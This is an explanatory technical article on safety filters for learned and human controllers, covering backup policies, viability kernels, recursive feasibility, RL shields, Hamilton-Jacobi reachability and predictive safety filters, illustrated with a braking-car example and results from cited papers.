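# Fallback actions and backup policies in safety filters

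## Why a safety filter needs a safe action in every state it allows

A safety filter sits between a machine and its controller, called the *nominal policy*, which can be a hand-written control law, a neural network or a person. At every step the nominal policy proposes an action, such as a throttle setting or a steering angle. The filter passes the action on unchanged if it can certify it as safe, and otherwise modifies or replaces it. The filter needs no information about how the nominal policy chooses its actions. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, regard this as a large practical advantage, because engineers can change the nominal policy and keep the old safety proof.

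Learned controllers have made filters more attractive because nobody can test such a controller in every situation it might meet. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that automated cars would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving to demonstrate the accident rates the field commonly requires. A filter instead offers a proof that the machine stays within a set of safe states, whatever the nominal policy proposes.

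A safety proof for a filter must above all rule out the case where the filter approves an action that breaks no rule now but leaves no safe action later. The filter could then reject the next proposed action, but it would have no safe action to use instead. So the filter must let the system enter only states where a safe action still exists.

The mathematics of this condition comes from viability theory and from the study of invariant sets in control engineering. Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory from the 1970s on for systems that must stay within given limits. Aviation engineers worked on the same problem under the name "run-time assurance", often with a human pilot as the nominal policy.

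### A car and an obstacle

A car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its distance to the obstacle is d, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by at most a. Steering plays no part. The only rule is that the car must not drive into the obstacle, so d must not fall below zero. (Rolling up to the obstacle and just touching it at a standstill counts as permitted, which keeps the formulas short.)

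The *state* of the system is the pair (d, v). The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment, which here means every state with d ≥ 0, at any speed.

Full braking brings the car to rest over a distance of v²/2a. If that distance fits into d, the car can stop in time. If it does not, no available action will help, because nothing in this example slows the car faster than full braking. The states from which the car can still avoid the obstacle are therefore those with

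v² ≤ 2ad.

The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which some sequence of available actions keeps the system in the constraint set forever. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a maximum braking deceleration of 6 m/s² needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m to stop. If it is 60 m from an obstacle, it still satisfies the constraint of not colliding, but it is outside the viability kernel. Even under full braking, it will hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

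Hobbs and colleagues use nearly the same example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, and call such states inevitable collision states. It is a standard point in control theory that a system that satisfies its constraints now may have no way of satisfying them later. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) begin their treatment of safety with this point in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*.

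Research communities use the word "safe" differently. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to states that break no rule, even though some of these states inevitably lead to failure. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reserve it for states from which the system can avoid failure indefinitely, so a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it is already unsafe. A claim that a filter "keeps the system in the safe set" could use either definition, but only the second guarantees that the system can still avoid failure later.

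A filter built on the first reading checks every half-second only whether the proposed action would break the rule by the next step. The car starts 100 m from the obstacle and coasts at 30 m/s, covering 15 m per step. The filter approves coasting to 85 m, then to 70, 55, 40, 25 and 10 m. It refuses the seventh proposal, which would carry the car into the obstacle. Full braking from 10 m then slows the car only to about 28 m/s before impact. The filter made its mistake five steps earlier, when it approved the move from 85 m to 70 m. That move broke no rule, but after it the car could no longer stop in time.

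### Handing over to the brakes

To avoid this, a designer can give the filter a *backup policy*, a controller fixed in advance that the filter can hand over to. For the car, this is full braking. The backup should bring the system to a *terminal set*, a set of states in which the system can stay safely indefinitely. For the car, these are the states at rest in front of the obstacle. Some vehicles cannot stop, so they need terminal sets in which they keep moving. Hobbs and colleagues mention loiter circles for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft.

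The *recoverable set* contains all states from which a given backup policy reaches the terminal set without leaving the constraint set. The filter predicts which state the proposed action leads to. If that state is recoverable, the filter approves the action. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy.

Run this filter on the car, again with half-second steps from 100 m.

At 100 m the nominal policy proposes to coast. The next state would be 85 m at 30 m/s, where braking needs 75 m, so the filter allows it. At 85 m the nominal policy proposes to coast again. This would bring the car to 70 m at the same speed, where braking still needs 75 m, so the filter applies the brakes instead. The car stops after 75 m and five seconds, with 10 m to spare.

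The car stops 10 m from the obstacle only if the brakes stay on to the end. Hobbs and colleagues call a filter *latched* if it holds the backup until some release condition is met, and *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the danger test passes again. Suppose the filter is unlatched and the nominal policy keeps proposing to coast. After two seconds of braking, the car is 37 m away at 18 m/s. Coasting for half a second would bring it to 28 m, where braking needs 27 m, so the filter allows it. The filter then brakes again, and the car stops 1 m from the obstacle. Both filters are safe in the theory's sense, though passengers would probably prefer the latched one.

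*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses a theorem prover to prove a condition of this kind for robots whose safe distance includes the braking distance v²/2b, where b is the braking power. A robot that decides only once per control cycle needs a further margin, and *SafeGuardPF* (2016) gives the full formula. For a stationary obstacle and a robot that holds its speed, the extra term is the distance covered in one cycle (the formula also has a factor of √2, which allows for motion in a plane). Without that factor, the car needs 75 m to brake plus 15 m for one cycle, or 90 m in total. Coasting is therefore acceptable at 100 m but not at 85 m, as in the run above.

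### Why a refusal never comes too late

The naive filter lacks *recursive feasibility*, the property that if the filter finds a safe action now, it will also find one at every later step. The proof that a filter with a backup policy has this property is short, and nearly all later work on the subject relies on it.

Let f(x, u) be the state that follows when the system takes action u in state x, β the backup policy, R the recoverable set and T the terminal set. In state x, the filter approves u if f(x, u) lies in R, and otherwise applies β(x). We claim that a system that starts in R never leaves R.

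Suppose the system is in R at some step. There are two cases.

- The filter approves the proposal. Then the next state lies in R, because that is exactly what the filter checked.
- The filter refuses, and the system takes the backup action. Since x lies in R, the backup has a run x, x₁, x₂, …, x_H that breaks no rule and ends in T. The next state is x₁. From x₁ the backup produces the same run without its first state and with one more state at the end. That extra state lies in T, because the backup never leaves T once it is there. So the run from x₁ also breaks no rule and ends in T, which means that x₁ lies in R.

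Either way the next state is in R, so the same argument applies at every later step. No state in R breaks a rule, so the system never breaks one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives the proof with these two cases. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) spells out the second case, which Bastani introduces with "clearly" and doesn't explain.

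In the car example, the filter could brake when it rejected coasting at 85 m because it had tested braking from that exact state half a second earlier, before allowing the car to reach it. Whenever the filter rejects an action, it can always use the backup that passed this test one step before. Hsu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result that covers many filter designs. They add that a filter might never apply its backup in practice, as it only has to keep the backup available.

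By the same argument, a filter should refuse an action when it can't confirm that the backup would work. A simulation of the backup may not finish in time, or may not reach the terminal set within the allowed number of steps. At 30 m/s the car needs ten half-second steps to stop, so an eight-step simulation would end before the car stopped. Bastani's filter refuses the proposed action in every such case. These refusals reduce performance but preserve the safety guarantee, because the system always has a safe backup action to take instead.

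Bastani tested the scheme in simulation on a cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole, which must stay within 0.15 radians of upright. He trained a neural network on runs of 200 steps, and on runs of that length the pole never went past the limit, with or without the filter. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unfiltered network kept the pole within the limit almost none of the time, while the filtered one kept it there throughout. On the short runs, where the network was safe without the filter, the filtered cart did not travel as far.

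### The terminal set, the recoverable set, the kernel and the constraint set

A set of states is *control invariant* if in each of its states some available action keeps the system inside the set. The recoverable set is control invariant because, as the proof showed, the backup action always keeps the system in it. The viability kernel is the largest control invariant set within the constraint set. The constraint set itself is usually not control invariant. For example, when the car is 10 m from the obstacle and moving at 30 m/s, every action leads to a collision within half a second.

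In the example so far, the recoverable set and the viability kernel were the same because full braking is the best the car can do. But if the designer worries about passengers and chooses a gentler backup that brakes at 3 m/s², while the brakes could manage 6, the four sets differ.

| Set | States of the car (all with d ≥ 0) | Highest speed allowed at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal set | v = 0 | 0 |
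| Recoverable set, backup at 3 m/s² | v² ≤ 6d | 19.0 m/s |
| Viability kernel, brakes at 6 m/s² | v² ≤ 12d | 26.8 m/s |
| Constraint set | any speed | no limit |

Each set lies inside the next. Terminal states are recoverable because a system in the terminal set has already reached it. Recoverable states are in the viability kernel because the backup is a sequence of available actions that avoids failure forever. No state in the kernel breaks a rule.

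None of these steps works in reverse. With the gentle backup, a car at 100 m and 30 m/s would need 150 m to stop, so it is outside the recoverable set, even though harder braking would easily prevent a collision. A successful test of the backup proves that a collision is avoidable, as *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013) notes for braking robots at a crossing. If the test fails, a collision may still be avoidable with a stronger backup.

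The gap between the recoverable set and the kernel is a common source of *conservatism*, where the filter intervenes even though the nominal policy would have stayed safe. For example, a driver who approaches at 30 m/s and plans to brake hard at 80 m would stop with 5 m to spare, but a filter with the gentle backup takes over before she gets closer than 150 m. According to Hsu and colleagues, a small terminal set has a similar effect, because it is harder for the backup to reach.

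In the extreme case, a filter allows only the terminal set, which is perfectly safe, but the car never moves. Bastani tested a similar filter on the cart, with a backup that could hold the pole steady near a resting point but could not return there from further away. The pole stayed up every time, but the cart hardly moved. So besides rescuing the system, the backup determines how much freedom the nominal policy has when nothing is wrong.

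To eliminate all avoidable conservatism, a designer would have to know the kernel itself. Finding it is easy for a car with two state variables but takes a great deal of computation for most real machines.

### What the proof assumes

The induction is valid, so the safety guarantee can fail in practice only if one of its five assumptions is false: the model is correct, the state estimate is correct, the backup executes, the system starts inside the recoverable set, and the terminal set stays safe.

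The filter uses a model to predict the next state and the backup's trajectory, and Hobbs and colleagues say that the guarantee is void when the real system deviates significantly from that model. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² while the model still uses 6, the filter lets the car coast until it is 85 m from the obstacle and then brakes. The car now needs 112.5 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s. The usual remedy is to plan for the worst case within some bound. A filter that always assumes 4 m/s² is safe on the wet road but brakes earlier than necessary on a dry one.

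Errors in the state estimate cause a similar problem. If the car is 85 m away but its sensor reads 90 m, coasting appears to leave it 75 m away, which is just enough. It actually leaves the car 70 m away, which is too close.

Mootz and colleagues study a harder version of this problem, in which the filter works from a compressed encoding of a camera image. If the encoder maps a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same code, no filter using that encoding can tell them apart. To reject every dangerous action, the filter must also reject safe ones that look identical. Mootz and colleagues also study a learned filter that rates the actions, with a threshold set by statistical calibration. Under suitable assumptions about the data, they show that the system leaves the recoverable set in any one step with at most a small chosen probability. This risk can accumulate over a drive of many thousands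 of steps, so the guarantee is much weaker than one that the system never leaves the set.

The backup also has to work when the filter triggers it. If the brakes respond 0.4 seconds late, the car travels 12 m before it begins to slow, which is more than the 10 m it had to spare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a fault in shared memory, power supply, scheduling or state estimation can disable the nominal policy and its safeguard together. The assumption that the two fail independently seems the easiest to overlook, since diagrams show them as separate components.

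The induction also has to start in a state where the backup is known to be safe. A filter switched on at 60 m and 30 m/s is too late to help. Bastani assumes a safe start, such as a robot at rest, which is easy to arrange for most machines. But the surroundings can also change the state. An obstacle that suddenly appears 60 m ahead puts the car outside the kernel even if the filter has worked correctly. For a robot exploring an unmapped but motionless environment, Hsu and colleagues describe a partial solution in which the filter refuses any action after which the robot could not stop within the space it has already identified as free. Obstacles beyond that space then pose no danger. If obstacles can move, the robot also needs assumptions about how fast they can approach.

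The proof also needs the terminal set to be safe indefinitely. For the car, being at rest in front of the obstacle meets this requirement only if nothing else on the road is moving. Industrial standards for automated vehicles also rely on stopping. Hess and colleagues explain that the standards require a fallback strategy for a vehicle that approaches or leaves its intended operating conditions, and that this strategy should lead to a *minimal risk condition*, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. For moving obstacles, the machine-checked proof for ground robots establishes *passive safety*, which requires a positive distance to the obstacle only while the robot is driving, so a collision after the robot has stopped does not violate it.

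## Computing all recoverable states in advance: grids, games and reachability

If a designer can compute the viability kernel, the filter needs no separate backup policy. It stores the kernel and approves any action that leads to another state in it. Because the kernel is control invariant, the filter can always replace a rejected action with one that keeps the system inside. For a car the replacement is usually braking, but for another machine it may be a turn or a burst of thrust. Hsu and colleagues call this design the "perfect" safety filter because it overrides only actions that would take the system out of the kernel at the next step.

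### Deleting states until nothing changes

For a system with finitely many states, a short procedure finds the kernel. It starts with the constraint set and deletes every state in which no action keeps the system in the set. Some of the remaining states may have depended on the deleted ones, so the procedure checks them again and repeats until a round deletes nothing.

In the earlier example of the car and the obstacle, suppose the distance d is a whole number from 0 to 20 and the speed v is a whole number from 0 to 3, which makes 84 states. At each step the driver changes v by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves forward by the new v. For example, braking at (d = 5, v = 3) takes the car to (3, 2). As before, d must not fall below 0. The table gives the smallest distance that remains after each round.

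| Speed | Constraint set | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 3 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 2 | d ≥ 3 | d ≥ 3 |
| v = 2 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 1 |
| v = 0 or 1 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 0 |

Round 1 deletes (0, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 2), where even braking carries the car into the obstacle. It keeps (2, 3), because braking there leads to (0, 2), which breaks no rule. Round 2 deletes (2, 3) as well, because (0, 2) has now been deleted and every action from (2, 3) leads either to a deleted state or into the obstacle. Round 3 deletes nothing. The result agrees with a direct count, since a car that brakes from speed 3 moves 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells before it stops.

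After k rounds, the surviving states are those from which the car can avoid the obstacle for at least k more steps. The final set is control invariant because the last round found, for every state in it, an action that keeps the car in the set. It is also the largest control invariant set within the constraint set. In any other such set, each state has an action that leads to a state in that same set, so no round can be the first to delete one of its states.

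A filter using this table lets a car at (8, 3) hold its speed once, which takes it to (5, 3). Holding it again would lead to (2, 3), so the filter brakes to (3, 2) instead. Next it lets the car hold its speed to (1, 2), then brakes twice more, stopping the car just as it touches the obstacle.

A filter that waits until the last possible step to act has to correct hard. In *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, Kalisiak and van de Panne built a filter for a simulated car that a person steers around a track. They expected drivers to find a sudden loss of control disorienting, so their filter looks several steps ahead and starts correcting earlier, which usually allows a gentler turn.

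### Adding an opponent

On an icy road, a moving car may slide one cell further than the driver intended. The driver must choose an action before knowing whether the car will slide, so a state survives a round only if some single action leads back into the set whether or not the car slides. The first step of braking may now take three cells instead of two from speed 3, and two instead of one from speed 2. The kernel shrinks to d ≥ 5 at v = 3 and d ≥ 2 at v = 2, and remains d ≥ 0 at lower speeds.

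If the icy road also slopes towards the obstacle, even a stationary car may slide one cell per step. Stopping is then no longer safe, and this car has no reverse gear. Each round deletes at least the states at the nearest remaining distance, whatever their speed, and after 21 rounds no state is left. An empty kernel means that no filter can guarantee the car's safety, and the designer learns this before deployment.

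Computer scientists describe the same calculation as a *safety game*, in which the controller chooses the actions and an opponent chooses the disturbances. The controller wins if the game never reaches a forbidden state. The *winning region* contains all states from which the controller can win whatever the opponent does, so it is the viability kernel with disturbances included.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

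*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses safety games to protect agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent has to try actions whose effects it has not yet learned, so a filter is useful during training as well as afterwards. The paper calls its filter a *shield*. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a coarse finite model of everything the environment might do. A program combines the rules and the abstraction into a game and computes its winning region.

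Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Once the valve opens, the level may rise by 6 litres before the valve can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Once the valve closes, the tank may lose 3 litres before the valve can reopen, so when the tank is nearly empty the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

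The three-second rule depends on when the valve last moved, which can't be determined from the water level alone. The program therefore adds a counter to the state for the time since that move, which makes the rule a condition on the state like any other. The full game has 602 states, most of them winning.

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing unsafe choices. In the second case, either the designer fixes one safe replacement for each situation, or the agent ranks its actions and the shield selects the highest-ranked safe one.

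The shield always has a safe action available, so it "cannot deadlock", as Alshiekh and colleagues put it. This follows by the same induction as for a filter with a backup policy. The shield lets the system enter only winning states, and in each of these, whatever the environment does next, some action leads to another winning state.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it forbids, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and in which the action could lead to an unavoidable violation. The actual environment may be more benign, so a coarse abstraction still makes the shield conservative. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, this counts as a win for the controller in the game, and the guarantee no longer holds.

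In two simulated grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or a moving opponent. In one of them, it also had to avoid standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Only robots without a shield broke these rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In another simulation, a car drove around a block, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The car cannot stop, so its fallback is to steer away from the wall. Its tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, and the shield receives a warning 60 pixels from a wall, which leaves enough room to turn away from a single wall. The car never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training.

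A shielded agent for the submarine game *Seaquest* scored as well as an unshielded one and always surfaced before its oxygen ran out. In the water tank task, shielded agents found the best policy sooner than unshielded ones. Computing the shield took two seconds or less in every case where Alshiekh and colleagues report a time.

These results are good evidence that a shield adds little overhead and does not hinder learning when a small, correct model exists, but they provide little evidence about cases where such a model is hard to get. In the grid worlds the abstraction was exact, and in *Seaquest* the agent saw only the screen while the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator.

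Requiring an action to work against every disturbance can also be too strict. On the sloping ice, it forbids every action. Other work, including *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), uses probabilities instead. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each outcome of an action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines probabilistic shields with a learned model.

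### The boundary and the value function

Continuous time has no next step to check, so invariance is tested at the boundary of the set, which the system must cross to leave. At each boundary state, some action must move the system inwards or along the boundary. This is Nagumo's condition, which dates from 1942.

Suppose the set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a smooth function whose gradient is not zero on the boundary, and let F(x, u) be the rate at which the state x changes under the action u. Nagumo's condition then requires that for every x with h(x) = 0 there is an action u with

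∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≥ 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes over time. For the car, the kernel is the set where h = 2ad − v² is at least zero. If the driver brakes at b, which can be at most a, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at rate b, so h changes at −2av + 2bv = −2v(a − b). This is zero under full braking and negative under anything gentler, so on the boundary of the kernel only full braking keeps the car in the kernel.

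The constraint set fails the same test. There h is d, which changes at rate −v however hard the driver brakes, because braking affects distance only through speed. *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*, by Turriff and Broucke, studies systems with this delay between action and safety margin. Its method gives the exact kernel under suitable conditions, and its examples are a pendulum on a cart, a four-state linear system and a fishery. For sets with corners, a cone of permitted directions replaces the gradient. *Safe-by-Design* (2025) uses this more general condition to prove recursive feasibility for an approximate predictive controller.

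Nagumo's condition can only check a candidate set. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* finds the kernel by calculating a number V(x) for every state x. Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin that is negative exactly when x breaks a rule. For the car, take ℓ = d. V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts at x and acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. The kernel is the set where V(x) ≥ 0.

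With discrete steps, and with f(x, u) again for the next state, V satisfies

V(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

a form that *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also uses. The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one that follows the best available action.

On the small grid, V starts equal to ℓ, and each round applies the equation once. At (2, 3), V starts at 2, drops to 0 after one round and to −1 after two, and then stays there. It turns negative in the same round that the deletion procedure removed the state. The final value of −1 means that the car would overrun the obstacle by one cell even under full braking.

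In continuous time, let V(x, t) be the smallest margin between time t and a final time T, again under the best choice of actions. The corresponding differential equation is

min { ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · F(x, u) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

At every state, neither term is negative and at least one is zero. If the first is zero, the margin will never fall below its current value. If the second is zero, V stays constant along the best path. With disturbances w, the rate also depends on w, and "max over u" becomes "max over u of min over w", because the opponent chooses w to lower V.

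A computer solves the equation backwards from T. If V stops changing as the period grows longer, the time derivative drops out. On the part of the kernel's boundary where ℓ is still positive, the best action then holds V at zero, which is Nagumo's condition again.

A controller that always took the action with the highest V would be safe but not very useful, because the car would brake wherever it was. A filter avoids this by letting the nominal policy act until V comes close to zero. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes this as the usual way to make the method less conservative.

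### The cost of a grid

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists handling nonlinear systems and bounded disturbances among the method's advantages. The method's main difficulty is the amount of computation. The standard solvers store V on a grid and must update every point at each time step. With M grid points for each of n state variables, the grid has Mⁿ points (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, 2026).

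With 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 grid points. A system with five variables needs 10 billion, which take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five variables. A robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so it needs 10²⁴ points. A computer that updated a trillion points per second would take about 30,000 years to update them all once.

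A coarser grid takes less computation but makes V less accurate, and any finite grid gives only an approximation. Chen and Tomlin avoid this tradeoff for systems that split into independent parts by reconstructing the full solution exactly from smaller ones, but most machines don't split so neatly. Moving obstacles also add computation. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that a solution holds for one arrangement of obstacles, and that solving the equation again whenever they move is impractical for a robot in operation.

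Many researchers now train a neural network to approximate V instead of computing it on a grid. *ConDR* (2026) credits an earlier method, DeepReach, with making larger problems tractable this way. Learned filters have since become much larger. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports one that takes more than 16,000 sensor inputs and prevents collisions on a physical model car in real time. But a network trained this way comes without a proof that the set it defines is control invariant.

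### How one wrong state breaks the guarantee

The car's kernel on the small grid has 80 states. Suppose a network learns the kernel correctly except that it also accepts (2, 3). The filter then allows the car to hold its speed at (5, 3), which takes it to (2, 3), where it can no longer avoid the obstacle.

Now suppose the network accepts only states in the kernel but omits the safe state (1, 2). From (3, 3), the only safe action is to brake, which leads to (1, 2), so the filter rejects every action at (3, 3). The learned set is therefore not control invariant, even though every state in it is safe.

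Whether an error breaks control invariance depends on how it varies across states. If a designer lowers every permitted speed in the continuous car example by 10%, the smaller set is still control invariant, because it is the kernel of a car with 19% weaker brakes. A network's errors are less uniform. Kalisiak and van de Panne classified states by their nearest sampled neighbour, and saw that wrongly accepted states could lead the system into unavoidable failure. They suggested shrinking the set by a small percentage, which reduces the number of wrongly accepted states but does not, in general, restore invariance.

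According to Jang and Xiao, learned value functions do not err consistently in one direction, so the network can wrongly accept states as safe when obstacles are arranged in rare ways. They train their network to satisfy an inequality version of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which biases the remaining error toward caution. This is better than just underestimating V because, in the version without a time horizon, a function that satisfied the inequality at every state would also satisfy Nagumo's condition on the boundary of the set it accepts. That set would then be control invariant as well as safe. However, it is difficult to satisfy the inequality at every state. On a quadrotor with ten state variables, their method collided markedly less often than the alternatives, but this does not guarantee safety.

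A formal verifier could close this gap. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) explains that learned certificates need such a check, but that repeated rounds of training and verification become computationally demanding in high-dimensional systems. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara (2025) accepts a probabilistic guarantee instead and uses statistical calibration to decide when the filter should take over.

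### Predictive control with an inexact set

The cautious error at (3, 3) is less serious than it looks because the car can brake through the missing state (1, 2) and reach (0, 1), which the learned set accepts. The car is outside the set for only one step and breaks no rule. A filter that checks only the next state misses this route, but a controller that plans several steps ahead can find it.

Such a controller uses *model predictive control*. At every step, it plans the next N steps but carries out only the first action. In the standard design, the plan must end in a control invariant set. If the set is inexact, there may be no plan that meets this requirement at some later step.

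In *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023) changed the requirement so that the step at which the plan must enter the learned set moves one step closer with each action. If the current plan enters the set at its tenth step, then after one action the rest of that plan enters it at step nine, so a plan that meets the new requirement certainly exists. The controller also searches for a plan whose last state lies in the set. When it finds one, it moves the requirement back to the end of the plan.

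If the robot is due to enter the learned set before the controller has found a new entry, it stops. A second calculation looks for a path from the robot's state in that set to a standstill. The set doesn't have to be invariant for this fallback to work, but the robot must be able to stop safely from every state in it, and the calculation must finish in time.

They tested the design on a simulated three-joint arm with a target close to one joint's limit. Each controller started from the same 100 positions, with the learned speed limits reduced by 2% as a margin.

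| Controller | Completed the task | Stopped safely | Violated a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition on the end of the plan | 69 | – | 31 |
| Penalty if the plan ends outside the set | 69 | – | 31 |
| Plan must end in the set, with emergency stop | 70 | 8 | 22 |
| Moving requirement, with emergency stop | 77 | 18 | 5 |

With a margin of 10%, violations fell from 22 to 9 for the controller whose plan must end in the set, and from 5 to 3 for the moving requirement. However, the emergency stop for the moving requirement took up to 0.08 seconds to compute, and the design allowed only one time step of 0.005 seconds. The simulation assumed that the stop would be computed in time, but a real arm could not have used this fallback as it stood.

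Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, corrected an error in the earlier proof of recursive feasibility. The proof assumed only that the system can return to the set within N steps from every state in it. But the number of steps may differ between states, and the controller may change its planned entry state each time it replans, so that the return never fits into the rest of the plan. The corrected theorem requires a single number of steps, at most N, that works for every state in the set. The car's kernel without (1, 2) meets this condition with two steps.

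They also analysed a controller that solves N planning problems, each requiring the plan to enter the set at a different step, and uses the plan that enters latest. This controller is recursively feasible under an even weaker condition. For some number r, every state that can reach the set in r steps must also be able to reach it at some later step within the plan.

To test how often learned sets meet these conditions, they sampled 100,000 states near the boundary of a set for an arm with four moving joints. Ordinary control invariance failed at 0.91% of the states, the condition for the moving requirement at 0.69%, and the condition for the N parallel plans at 0.02%. The theorem allows no exceptions, so even at 0.02% the guarantee does not strictly apply.

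The emergency stop had also become fast enough to be practical, taking 1.7 milliseconds to compute on average and meeting the 5-millisecond limit in 99.76% of cases. In 400 simulated runs per controller, the moving requirement failed in fewer than 2% once the safety margin exceeded 30%. A physical six-joint arm then followed a box in a person's hand without violating any limit, although friction in the joints meant that its planner used its own predictions instead of sensor readings. Preparing the training data for the learned set, which covered five of the joints, had taken about 72 hours.

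One controller in the simulated comparison never failed. It used no learned set and accepted only plans that ended with the arm at rest. This restriction slowed its progress towards the target, and its cost was always more than 30% above the optimum, compared with 15 to 18% for the controllers that used the learned set.

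## Planning an escape at every step: the predictive safety filter

The controllers for the robot arm planned several steps ahead to reach a target. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses the same kind of planning only to keep a system safe and leaves the task to the nominal policy. At each step, a solver looks for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, and which satisfies the constraints and ends in a terminal set.

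This *predictive safety filter* needs neither the viability kernel nor a backup policy that can return the system to safety from far away. Schoellig and colleagues describe Bastani's filter from the first section as a variant that simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan.

### The optimisation problem

Let x be the current state, p the proposed action, f the model, U the set of available actions, X the constraint set and T the terminal set. The solver chooses N actions u₀, …, u_{N−1}, which lead through the states x₀, …, x_N. It has to

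minimise ‖p − u₀‖

subject to

- x₀ = x
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with uᵢ in U and xᵢ in X, for i = 0, …, N − 1
- x_N in T.

The solver minimises a quantity that depends only on the first action, u₀. If some valid plan starts with p, the solver picks u₀ = p and the filter changes nothing. The other actions are needed only to prove that an escape exists.

Suppose the car from the earlier example uses half-second steps, plans of 12 steps and a terminal set that contains only states at rest. At 100 m and 30 m/s, the filter lets the car coast, as before. At 85 m, coasting is no longer possible. The filter with a fixed backup applied the full brakes there, but the solver finds that braking at about 1.9 m/s² for the next half-second is just enough, because full braking afterwards would stop the car exactly at the obstacle. After that half-second the car must brake fully, so choosing the smallest correction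 at one step can make a hard correction necessary later.

The filter must do this calculation while the system is running, whereas a reachability method does most of its computation in advance. The difficulty depends on the model. According to Schoellig and colleagues, linear dynamics with linear constraints give a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that solvers handle reliably. Nonlinear dynamics give a nonconvex problem, for which a solver can fail to find a plan even when one exists.

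### The shift argument

Suppose the terminal set T lies inside X and has a *terminal controller* κ that keeps the system in T. This means that for every x in T, the action κ(x) is available and the next state f(x, κ(x)) is also in T.

Let u₀\*, …, u\*_{N−1} be the plan the solver has just found and x₀\*, …, x_N\* its states. The filter applies u₀\*. If the model is correct, the next state is x₁\*. To get a plan for that state, drop the first action of the old plan and append the terminal controller's action:

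u₁\*, u₂\*, …, u\*_{N−1}, κ(x_N\*).

This plan passes through x₁\*, …, x_N\*. These states all satisfy the constraints because the old plan already passed through them and x_N\* lies in T. The appended action keeps the system in T. The new plan therefore meets every condition, so the problem has a solution at the next step. By the same induction as for a fixed backup, the problem has a solution at every later step, so the filter is recursively feasible.

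This proof does not use the proposed action p. Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis*, make the same point about their filter, whose feasibility does not depend on the cost function. The solver will usually return a plan other than the shifted one, but the shifted plan guarantees that a feasible plan exists.

Wabersich and Zeilinger use a slightly weaker condition in their 2018 paper. Once the system has reached T, their terminal controller must keep it within the constraints forever, but the system may leave T again. In one of their examples, a motor swings a pendulum up from its hanging position, and the angle must stay between −90 and 190 degrees. The terminal set contains angles within 30 degrees of hanging and speeds up to 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller applies no torque. A pendulum released at 30 degrees passes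 the bottom much faster than 30 degrees per second, so it leaves T but stays far from both angle limits.

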